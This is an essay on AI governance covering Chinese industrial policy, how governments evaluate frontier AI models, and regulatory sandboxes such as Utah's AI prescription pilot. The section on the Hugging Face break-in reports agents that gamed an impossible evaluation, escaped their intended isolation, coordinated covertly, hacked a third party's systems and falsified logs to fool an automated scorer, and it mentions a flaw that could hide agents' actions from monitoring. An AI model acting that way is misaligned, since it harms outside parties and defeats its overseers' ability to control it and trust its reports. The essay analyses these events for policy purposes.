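The strongest defence of Chinese industrial policy is that it produces competitive companies despite its waste. Wang gives the example of electric cars, where subsidies and easy licences helped about 500 ventures start between 2015 and 2019. Roughly 400 of them later closed, but the survivors had learned to produce so cheaply that BYD sold about 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla in 2025. AI companies may be following the same path, as falling prices at home push them to look for customers abroad.

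This is a serious argument, but the survivors are easier to see than the failures. DiPippo and colleagues describe Wuhan Hongxin, a chip company that received large sums of state money and collapsed. A full account would have to include every industry in which the money produced no company like BYD. China could also afford its car strategy because a country with 1.4 billion people and a dense network of suppliers can start 500 companies, lose 400 and still have an industry. A smaller country that copied the guidance funds might bear the losses without gaining an industry.

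Comparisons within China are more informative than comparisons with the United States, because every Chinese company faces the same export controls and can sell to the same national market. The venture study by Beraja and colleagues is therefore better evidence than any count of data centres. It supports the limited claim that local governments can find promising companies that private investors overlook, and that their money attracts further investment. It does not show that the central government chose the right industries, or that China would have weaker models without the funds. The United States is also not a clean example of a market without state direction, since its companies have the best chips partly because the government denies them to rivals.

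A strong state may help AI most with electricity supply. Data centres need abundant power, and Chinese solar capacity grew by about 950 gigawatts in five years, according to Jeremy Wallace in the DigiChina forum. But Wallace also says that China's clean energy plans have tended to set targets too low. Public support and competition among manufacturers raised solar growth far above the last plan's target.

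Chinese planners seem to have drawn a similar lesson about research. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes that the new Five-Year Plan gives leading companies in state-funded projects more freedom to choose their technical approach, their partners and how they spend the money. The state still makes AI a priority and provides part of the funding, but it leaves more of the decisions that require technical knowledge to the companies.

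## Whether governments can see and judge frontier AI

Chinese planners can leave technical choices to companies because a company that chooses badly usually loses its own money. A government can't rely on a developer in the same way to judge whether a new AI model could help criminals attack hospitals, because the developer wants to sell the model. All three governance models therefore need someone independent who can check the developer's claims.

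### Six ways of finding out

Governments learn about frontier models in six main ways, and each leaves something out:

- Published safety frameworks: the developer writes down which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders can compare the promise with the conduct, but the developer can rewrite the promise. In 2023 Anthropic undertook to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it built a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released such a model without the detailed warning tests it had promised for the fourth level, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.
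- Incident reports: these describe real failures, which no test can fully anticipate. They arrive after the event and cover only what the company noticed and the law defines as an incident.
- Audits: an outsider checks whether the company follows its own framework. A company with a weak framework can pass.
- Tests before release: testers measure directly what a model can do. They miss models that the company never releases, and they may look at the wrong thing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the booking will not see a serious mistake the agent made on the way.
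- Inspectors inside companies: they can follow training, internal use and security alerts as they happen, as far as the company lets them.
- Filing before public launch: the government gets a register of products and a chance to refuse one, but learns only what its form asks for.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is the best available test of these methods. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, programs that pursue a task by themselves, and tried to keep them off the internet. Many agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for ways to cheat, found one another through an internal store of software packages, and broke into Hugging Face for clues to how OpenAI scored the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised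 message board and about 700 that joined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The technical report from OpenAI makes it possible to follow who knew what, and when:

- Late May: agents get onto the internet during training, and an internal team notices both this and the message board.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop it.
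- 5 July: after the software store crashes, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of it. They take it offline, and hacking tests resume two days later.
- 11 to 13 July: agents break into Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces a security incident. The next day OpenAI gets in touch as a worried customer, to ask about its own data.
- 19 and 20 July: a new alert about OpenAI's own network leads its staff to a set of stolen credentials. Hugging Face confirms that it has already replaced two of them.
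- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.

The victim announced the break-in before OpenAI learned, 23 days after the June alert, that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's timeline shows no government agency taking part in the discovery. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Most of the six methods would have missed the attack. The model behind most of it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so neither a test before release nor a filing before launch would have covered it. The company had also left off the safeguards it builds into its public products, to measure the models at full strength. An inspector based at OpenAI might have asked in June why the test was still running. But OpenAI's staff saw the alert and let the test go on, and in early July the incident-response leaders did not grasp that the agents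 were communicating, so an inspector would have needed the skill to recognise the signs as well as permission to see them.

Afterwards OpenAI gave access to three outsiders, two from the non-profit evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, for a total of six days. They took no payment and received more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, and the company could redact anything that was not already public. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, they found that agents had falsified parts of the record, for example by making one command appear in place of another. The falsifications targeted an automated scorer, not people, but they could also have misled an official who relied on the same logs.

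### Four public bodies

The United States, Britain, the EU and China each have a public body that is supposed to know about frontier AI models. These bodies differ more in what information they are allowed to demand than in how they use it.

| Body | Money and staff | Legal power | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | $10–15 million a year | None of its own | Voluntary, from the five main US developers |
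| UK: AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | None of its own | Voluntary; two US developers reportedly withheld models in September 2026 |
| EU: AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | Can demand documents and model access, fine a developer and restrict a model | By right since August 2026 |
| China: Cyberspace Administration | No separate public figure | Can refuse a public launch | Services that companies file for launch |

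The administration has renamed the American centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. IFP, a think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and considers even that far too small. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to give the centre a legal foundation, thinks it needs close to $100 million. Federal salaries are capped at around $250,000, which America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls a fraction of what industry pays even for median AI talent. At the end of September the centre's Frontier Assessment team was not hiring, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that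 houses the centre.

The centre's access to models is much better than its budget. By May 2026 all five major American developers had agreed to let it examine models before release, and it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its weakness is independence. In April Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became director after giving up Anthropic shares, and lost the job four days later. White House officials were reportedly uneasy about his tie to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. The next director resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its findings, and by November its staff were reporting informally to a White House office. Some observers told the Associated Press that this could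 bring the centre more influence and money, but Congress, courts and hospitals can make little use of findings reported privately to the president's staff.

Britain's institute has far more money but no more legal power. For three years it could usually test leading American models before release. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it withheld the model from every organisation outside the United States. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Even a foreign government with excellent engineers can therefore depend on Washington's goodwill for access to American models.

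Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can require a developer to hand over documents, open a model to evaluation and mitigate serious risks. But its staff include lawyers, economists and administrators, and they work on many things besides frontier models.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has the most complete register. Since August 2023, companies have had to write a safety assessment of any chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion, and file the service with the regulator, before offering it to the public. The regulator's provincial office checks and tests the service, and the national office makes the final decision and publishes the names of the services it accepts. By the end of March 2025 it had accepted 346.

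A 2024 technical standard sets out what the filing measures. The company needs a pool of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from threats to state power and "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. The American government has no such test with published pass marks. The test provides little evidence of whether a model can hack a bank. The standard also exempts systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, which would include a Chinese equivalent of OpenAI's prototype.

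### What American states require

Congress has passed no law on reporting AI incidents, so the main legal duties in the United States come from three states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and regularly send the office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls this kind of mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than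 detailed rules can.

Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the state laws do not capture the Hugging Face attack. California's definition of an incident includes loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the attack. The definition also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely, which a company could dispute.

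The reporting deadlines matter less than the event that triggers them. If New York's 72 hours had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, they would have ended on 23 July, two days after OpenAI went public. If they had started on 5 July, when responders found agents in control of an internal system, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in. A law that covered such near misses would give officials a chance to act, but it would also produce many insignificant reports, which the state government would have to separate from the serious ones.

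In November, California used its ordinary legal powers to sue OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit lets a state demand internal documents under a judge's supervision, which no one can do under a voluntary agreement, but it comes too late to warn anybody.

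### Federal control without a statute

Executive Order 14409 left officials to work out the details of its voluntary early-access framework. They showed the result to selected companies in early August but did not let them photograph it. People who saw it told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither term clearly. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that officials from several parts of the administration, rather than a single office, would carry out the review. During the review, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it.

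These rules could improve security, but they start too late to help with a model like OpenAI's prototype, and companies heard that they should share versions as close to release as possible. The framework also has no process for reporting incidents publicly. The White House order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company could not sue under it if its review ran past 30 days.

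The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides who meets it, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch its errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on the developers' money. The reform would be inexpensive and would keep classified information secret. Smaller companies have a different complaint. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports critics' fear that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start.

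Ten days after the president signed the order, the administration imposed a much less voluntary measure, an export order against Anthropic. This letter from the Commerce Department, dated 12 June, required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to Mythos or Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026). An American engineer using Mythos to repair a water company's software would have lost access too. Without a published technical finding, outsiders cannot tell whether the export order prevented an attack or only delayed repairs in the 18 days before the department lifted it.

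After the summer's incidents, the administration turned to a general promise from AI companies. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers. Unlike the June order, the accord covers models in training. It creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding.

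On 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines with the government, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process to keep its models from getting into other computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 minimum standards for internal controls should be in place, and a board committee should have met to review compliance. The companies, or people they pay, do all of this checking. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

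The three bills before Congress in December would put some of these arrangements into law without displacing stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, a rule that would not have covered a prototype OpenAI kept to itself. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the July case. It would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

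Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That makes a vote more likely in 2027, but Democrats are well short of the two-thirds needed in each house to override a presidential veto.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the meantime, the closest thing to a resident inspector is an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company under contract. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and internal tools like those of its own risk team. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged matters and model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR needs no approval to publish. Anthropic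 can insist on redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic's second tier of evaluators receives less information but can publish freely, while those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Readers of any "independent" assessment of Anthropic should therefore check which tier its writers were in.

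OpenAI's arrangement, announced in November, is narrower. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each examine particular questions. Apollo, for instance, will have a team of six spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's publishing terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

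That last rule limits the kind of knowledge an insider is there to get. If an engineer told an assessor that the on-call team had ignored three alerts this month, the assessor would have to find the alerts in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees who are not on an approved list can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo until Apollo has involved OpenAI, and that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access". The company says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

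Even restricted access can help outside evaluators find important flaws. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks from 21 July. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a summary, with redactions that the researchers could not disclose. OpenAI told the researchers it had since patched the flaws affecting its products, but they had not verified this.

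### Pressure in place of law

Some people conclude from all this that the United States does not need a statute, and on access they are right. By 2026 the government had early access to models from every major American developer, and no company had gone to court over the testing agreements. The accord came about two months after the Hugging Face attack, while a new statute would probably have taken years. OpenAI says that its new assessors help it meet the accord's commitments. Companies have reason enough to cooperate because the government buys their products, controls their exports and can summon their chief executives to the White House. Despite its legal powers, the European Commission can't yet point to a comparable list of tests.

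But the same pressure can also restrict access. If the reports about September are accurate, an informal request from the White House was enough to keep Britain's institute from examining two companies' new models. The American centre stopped publishing without any change in the law. The Next Web describes the secret federal review as a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. A future administration could use the review to block a company whose politics it dislikes or to favour a friend, and outsiders would struggle to show which had happened. Evaluators also depend on developers, who can limit their access or end the arrangement.

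A statute can also fail if Congress underfunds the agency or an administration declines to enforce the rules. But it gives courts, journalists and the next Congress a public standard for judging what officials did. Without requiring licences, a short law could oblige frontier developers to admit government testers and report near misses, let the testers publish their results after removing dangerous details, and protect the director from dismissal for an unwelcome finding. It would need to cover models in internal use, because that is where the July attack began.

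In the release case, American officials could probably examine the model within the 30 days, since it is a closed model with obvious hacking ability. If they found that the safeguards failed, they could ask the developer to wait. If it refused, they would have to either let the release go ahead or issue something like the June export letter, which would block foreign users and might force the company to shut out everyone else. The EU's AI Office could demand access and restrict the model in its market, if it had enough engineers to make the case in time. Britain's institute could examine the model only if invited. China's regulator could refuse the launch outright, but its standard questions test a model's political answers more than its ability to write attack programs.

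## What sandboxes and policy trials teach

Officials who cannot judge a product from its paperwork can let a limited number of people use it and watch what happens. Supporters of the experimental model expect this to improve the law as well as the product. So far sandboxes have clearly helped companies raise money, and Utah's has taught officials how to run a better sandbox, but there is much less evidence that sandboxes lead to better rules.

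### How a sandbox runs

Utah has the best-documented AI sandbox in the United States. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", Utah's name for waivers. The one that has drawn most attention covers Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. It went through the usual stages:

1. Application: the company describes its product and its safety plan. Officials review the plan, consult outside experts and try to break a demonstration version, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*.
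2. Waiver: the two sides signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025. Utah's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a licence, or against doctors merely for being the named prescriber. Federal law still applies, and an injured patient can still sue.
3. Limits: the AI may renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, from a list of about 190 common drugs. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.
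4. Supervision in phases: for the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors check every decision afterwards. From then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month.
5. Reporting: every month the company reports how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm that it learns of.
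6. Exit: the agreement lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. Either side can end it at any time, and the company owes a final report within 30 days of the end.

The agreement does not oblige anyone to decide, at the end, whether Utah should change its prescription law.

Two earlier waivers were smaller. In December 2024 the office signed an agreement with ElizaChat, which makes a mental wellness app for teenagers. If the app strays into conversations that only a licensed therapist may have, the company gets 30 days to correct the problem, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. Dentacor, which runs mobile dental clinics in shelters and recovery programmes, received 12 months to test an AI tool that helps read X-rays. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains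 that supervision rules can limit how many patients such clinics see. Of the three companies, only Doctronic appears to have detailed public results.

Utah's clearest example of learning that led to a law came from a study rather than a waiver. According to the Pro-Human AI Initiative's *About the Initiative*, the office's white paper on AI in mental health fed into HB 452, which requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to protect personal information. The legislature passed the law in early 2025, only a few months after the ElizaChat agreement, so results from that trial can hardly have shaped it.

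### Doctronic's first results

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle. The system checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The company charged $4 per renewal at launch.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the figures Utah released in May 2026 for the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewal in 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other six. They thought about 19 of the 28 referrals were right and nine were too cautious. Officials called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

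The doctors who reviewed these renewals worked with Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports a more flattering figure, that at least one of two doctors approved in 97% of cases. The second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had held back, and apparently only those, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. A fairer method would also send a random sample of approvals to a second doctor, without revealing the first doctor's opinion.

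The office's status report, the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, was written about three months into the pilot and contains only limited findings. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the company rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses. The state had no robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measures of benefit to later phases.

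The pilot was still in its first phase in August, ten months after the signatures, although the agreement limits that phase to 250 patients. Either few people had used the service, or the state was counting differently from the agreement. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* relayed a January press report that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Accounts of the second phase differ too. The agreement requires doctors to review all renewals for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare describes a check on 10% of cases, which would be about 100.

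The trial has still changed the service. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck that officials showed the state's Medical Licensing Board, reports one drug removed from the approved list, stronger requirements on health records and continuity of care, clearer terms on liability, and an outside check of the company's data. The health records question is a good example of learning during a trial. In May the office wrote a memorandum on whether the AI should have to see a patient's existing medical record. It compared the ideal with the information doctors normally have when they renew a prescription, which is the right comparison because a busy doctor may renew one without speaking to the patient.

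The state also learned that it had consulted doctors too late. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had heard of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Officials refused, saying that a doctor was approving every renewal, and later set up a joint working group with the board. The disagreement is partly about what the trial will lead to. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) portrays doctors as slowing cheap and accessible care, while the head of the American Medical Association fears that renewals will lead to AI ordering diagnostic tests. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, worries more specifically that once a tool is in use, its maker can change it substantially without the scrutiny it faced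 at the start.

### Pass marks for the next pilots

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more clinical pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions, much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will write home exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health goes further, with an app that will examine photographs of a patient's face and issue a first prescription for acne cream. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes how physician oversight of Nolla's app loosens in stages. At first, two physicians review every prescription. To move to retrospective review, the app must match the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a sign that the patient should not have the drug. In the last phase, physicians review at least 10% of cases.

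These pass marks improve on Doctronic's agreement, which listed what the company would measure but set no score it had to reach. The rule also has to specify the method of counting. If Utah had applied a 95% standard to Doctronic, the company would have failed on its first reviewers' 91% and passed on the 97%.

Officials now have about 40 more proposals to consider and have begun to ask what permanent rules the pilots might lead to. Their slides list four candidates: AI that works under a doctor's supervision, a licence for AI modelled on a doctor's training, approval through clinical trials, and monitoring over the whole life of a product. The pilots could help officials choose among these only if different pilots tested different candidates and measured the same outcomes. Successful pilots under one candidate would show that it can work, but not that it is the best of the four.

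### What the British financial sandbox shows

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) launched the world's first regulatory sandbox in 2015. It admitted start-ups in groups of about 25, gave each firm a case officer, and let them test products on a limited number of customers for six months. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), the best statistical study of any such sandbox, compares how much money these firms raised before and after entry.

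The FCA picked promising firms for its sandbox, so simply comparing them with other firms would mislead. Because the 118 firms entered in five groups at different times, the researchers could compare firms already inside with firms that had passed the same selection but would enter later. They also matched sandbox firms with outsiders of similar age, industry and location. Both methods gave similar results. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000, and their chance of raising any rose by 50% (for example, from 20% to 30%).

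This is good evidence about funding, but it doesn't show whether the products were safe or the rules improved. Cornelli and colleagues write that it was too early to assess the effects on consumers or financial stability. The effect on funding was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, when firms were still testing, and was small and statistically insignificant after four. Investors were probably responding to the regulator's decision to admit a firm, before the test had shown much about its product. The researchers similarly view admission as a certificate of quality, and they find that case officers reduce the cost of dealing with the rules.

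An official certificate is useful to an honest start-up, but it can mislead customers if the regulator has only agreed to monitor the company. Utah tries to prevent this in its agreement with Doctronic, which states that the waiver is not an endorsement and bars the company from mentioning it in advertising without permission.

### Why Chinese trials flatter the policies they test

A government can also try out a policy in a few places before applying it everywhere. China has done this on a larger scale than any other country. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 such trials between 1980 and 2020. About 54% of the policies became national and 46% did not, so the trials were more than a formality.

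The economists found three problems. First, in 80.7% of the trials, the chosen places were richer on average than those left out, although the national planning commission's own principles call for representative sites. Local officials who wanted promotion were keener to take part, and ministers' personal connections influenced the choice. Second, local governments spent almost 5% more on the policy's field during a trial, and this extra spending did not recur when the policy went national. Third, the central government did not fully correct for either distortion. A policy was more likely to become national when a trial site happened to receive a windfall from land sales unrelated to the policy's merits.

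Suppose a subsidy for factory AI raises output by 6% in a rich coastal city, where engineers are plentiful, and by 1% in a poor inland one. A trial on the coast would make the subsidy look six times as effective as it would be inland, and a mayor hoping for promotion might inflate the result further by adding city money. Wang and Yang find that after policies go national, places that resemble the trial sites gain more from them. China's pilot bases for industrial AI could easily produce similarly misleading results.

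The study covers all kinds of policy, from carbon trading to farm insurance, not AI in particular. It also leaves out local ideas that never reached the central government. But the same pressures exist elsewhere. A company that applies for a sandbox chooses its easiest product, assigns its best staff and knows that officials are watching. Doctronic's doctors may read the first 250 cases more carefully than the ten-thousandth.

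Tighter control from Beijing has not obviously improved the trials. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) report in *Laboratories of Autocracy* that a shift towards central control after 2013 reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost. The remedy for biased trials is to choose sites better and judge the results more sceptically, neither of which requires less local freedom.

### How many clean cases prove safety

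Even an honest trial can miss a rare harm. To support its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 online urgent-care consultations that recorded no "clinical hallucinations", meaning medical facts that the AI had made up. That result does not rule out a low rate of hallucinations.

Suppose each case carries the same probability of harm, *p*, and the cases are independent. The chance of *n* harmless cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the 95% upper bound on the risk at the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%, because any higher risk would probably have caused harm by then. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small risks, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so the upper bound is *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

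| Cases with no harm | Risks that they rule out |
|---|---|
| 250 (Doctronic's first phase) | above 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 500 (the company's study) | above 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| 1,250 (first and second phases) | above 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 300,000 | above 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

So the 500 clean consultations are compatible with an error rate of one in 200. Suppose that AI renewals seriously harm one patient in 10,000. In a state with a million renewals a year, that would be 100 people. Yet the first two phases together, with one renewal per patient, would have an 88% chance of including no such case.

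The third phase would close the gap slowly, since doctors reviewing 1,000 renewals a month would need 25 years to reach 300,000. The state could gather evidence much faster by following every patient through hospital and pharmacy records instead of asking doctors to reread a sample of conversations, because every renewal would then count. At present the company has to report only the harms it becomes aware of, and a patient who has a bad reaction may go to a hospital whose staff have never heard of Doctronic.

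The same arithmetic applies to Nolla's hard stops. If only ten patients in a phase have a condition that should stop the prescription, and the app catches all ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The number of dangerous cases therefore matters more here than the total, so officials should count them and add simulated ones if there are too few.

Showing that an AI is as safe as a doctor takes even more cases. If ordinary renewals harm one patient in 1,000 and AI renewals harm two, a trial needs about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

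These figures reflect only the evidence from the cases, and officials may reasonably rely on other knowledge too. Renewing a drug that a patient has taken safely for years is less dangerous than choosing a new one, and pharmacists provide another check. But the formula assumes that the product stays the same. If the company updates its model after 1,000 cases, some of that evidence no longer applies, so Mello's worry about changes has a statistical basis.

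The method does not work for catastrophic risks. A risk of one in 100,000 may be acceptable for a skin rash but not for an attack that shuts down hospitals across a country. Nobody can run 300,000 trials of such an attack, and one harmful result would be a disaster.

The release case shows how little a short trial can prove. Suppose the developer gives the model to 50 vetted defenders for the 30 days, and each uses it 200 times. If none of the 10,000 sessions leads to misuse, the upper bound on the misuse rate is 0.03%. At that rate, a million public sessions a day could still include up to 300 misuses. The bound is also too optimistic for a public release, because vetted defenders don't behave like criminals.

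Engineers who deal with rare disasters often test each safeguard separately and combine the results. If a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails once in 100 attempts, all three should fail together about once in a million attempts, provided the failures are independent. But a skilled attacker who gets past one filter may get past the other two with the same trick. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents shared their findings with one another, which made failures even less independent.

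A sandbox is a good tool for harms that are frequent, small and repairable. For catastrophic harms, a trial can still reveal near misses, and testers who deliberately try to cause a failure learn far more per attempt than ordinary users do. But a month without incidents in a sandbox should carry almost no weight in a decision to release a model with dangerous abilities.

### Sandboxes in the EU, Texas and Congress

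The EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one sandbox. The original deadline was August 2026, but EU legislators later postponed it. A company in a sandbox is not fined if it follows the agreed plan and, in good faith, the authority's guidance, but it remains liable for damage.

Spain created a pilot sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, before the EU AI Act was final, and chose 12 high-risk AI systems to take part. Their developers practised meeting the Act's requirements, and the government published guides based on the experience. Companies can learn from this what compliance involves, but the pilot cannot show whether a requirement protects anybody, because every participant follows the same requirements. Recording how many hours each requirement takes and what faults it uncovers would at least help EU legislators see which duties take the most work relative to their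 benefit.

Texas's approach is closer to Utah's. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, lets a state agency approve tests of up to 36 months, during which the attorney general cannot pursue a company for breaking a waived rule. Participants report every quarter. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that the Utah and Texas schemes may satisfy the federal government's call for "minimally burdensome" oversight of AI. The law firm Hooper Lundy says Arizona and Delaware also have active sandboxes, and expects more disputes like the one Utah had with its medical board.

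Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a federal AI sandbox. Companies could ask the White House's science and technology office to waive or modify federal rules for two years at a time, up to ten years in total. The office could overrule an agency that refused. Critics such as the consumer group Public Citizen regard this as deregulation because a political office could exempt companies from rules that protect the public. Supporters answer that applicants would have to explain the risks and how they would reduce them, that companies would still be liable for harm, and that reports to Congress would show which rules are out of date.

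Both sides have a point, and the length of the waiver matters. Two years is enough to learn whether a rule about paper records, for example, serves any purpose when software keeps the files. After ten years, the exempt companies will have built their business around the exemption and will fight to keep it. The bill would be easier to defend as an experiment if it made renewal depend on results measured by someone outside the company.

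### What a trial needs

- A question: officials should write down beforehand what they want to know and which rule the answer could change. "Do patients whose prescriptions an AI renews end up in hospital more often than others?" is a usable question, whereas "Is AI promising in healthcare?" is not.
- A comparison group: the trial needs similar people who get the ordinary service, and a lottery is the best way to choose them. It also prevents officials from picking the richest city and companies from picking the easiest patients.
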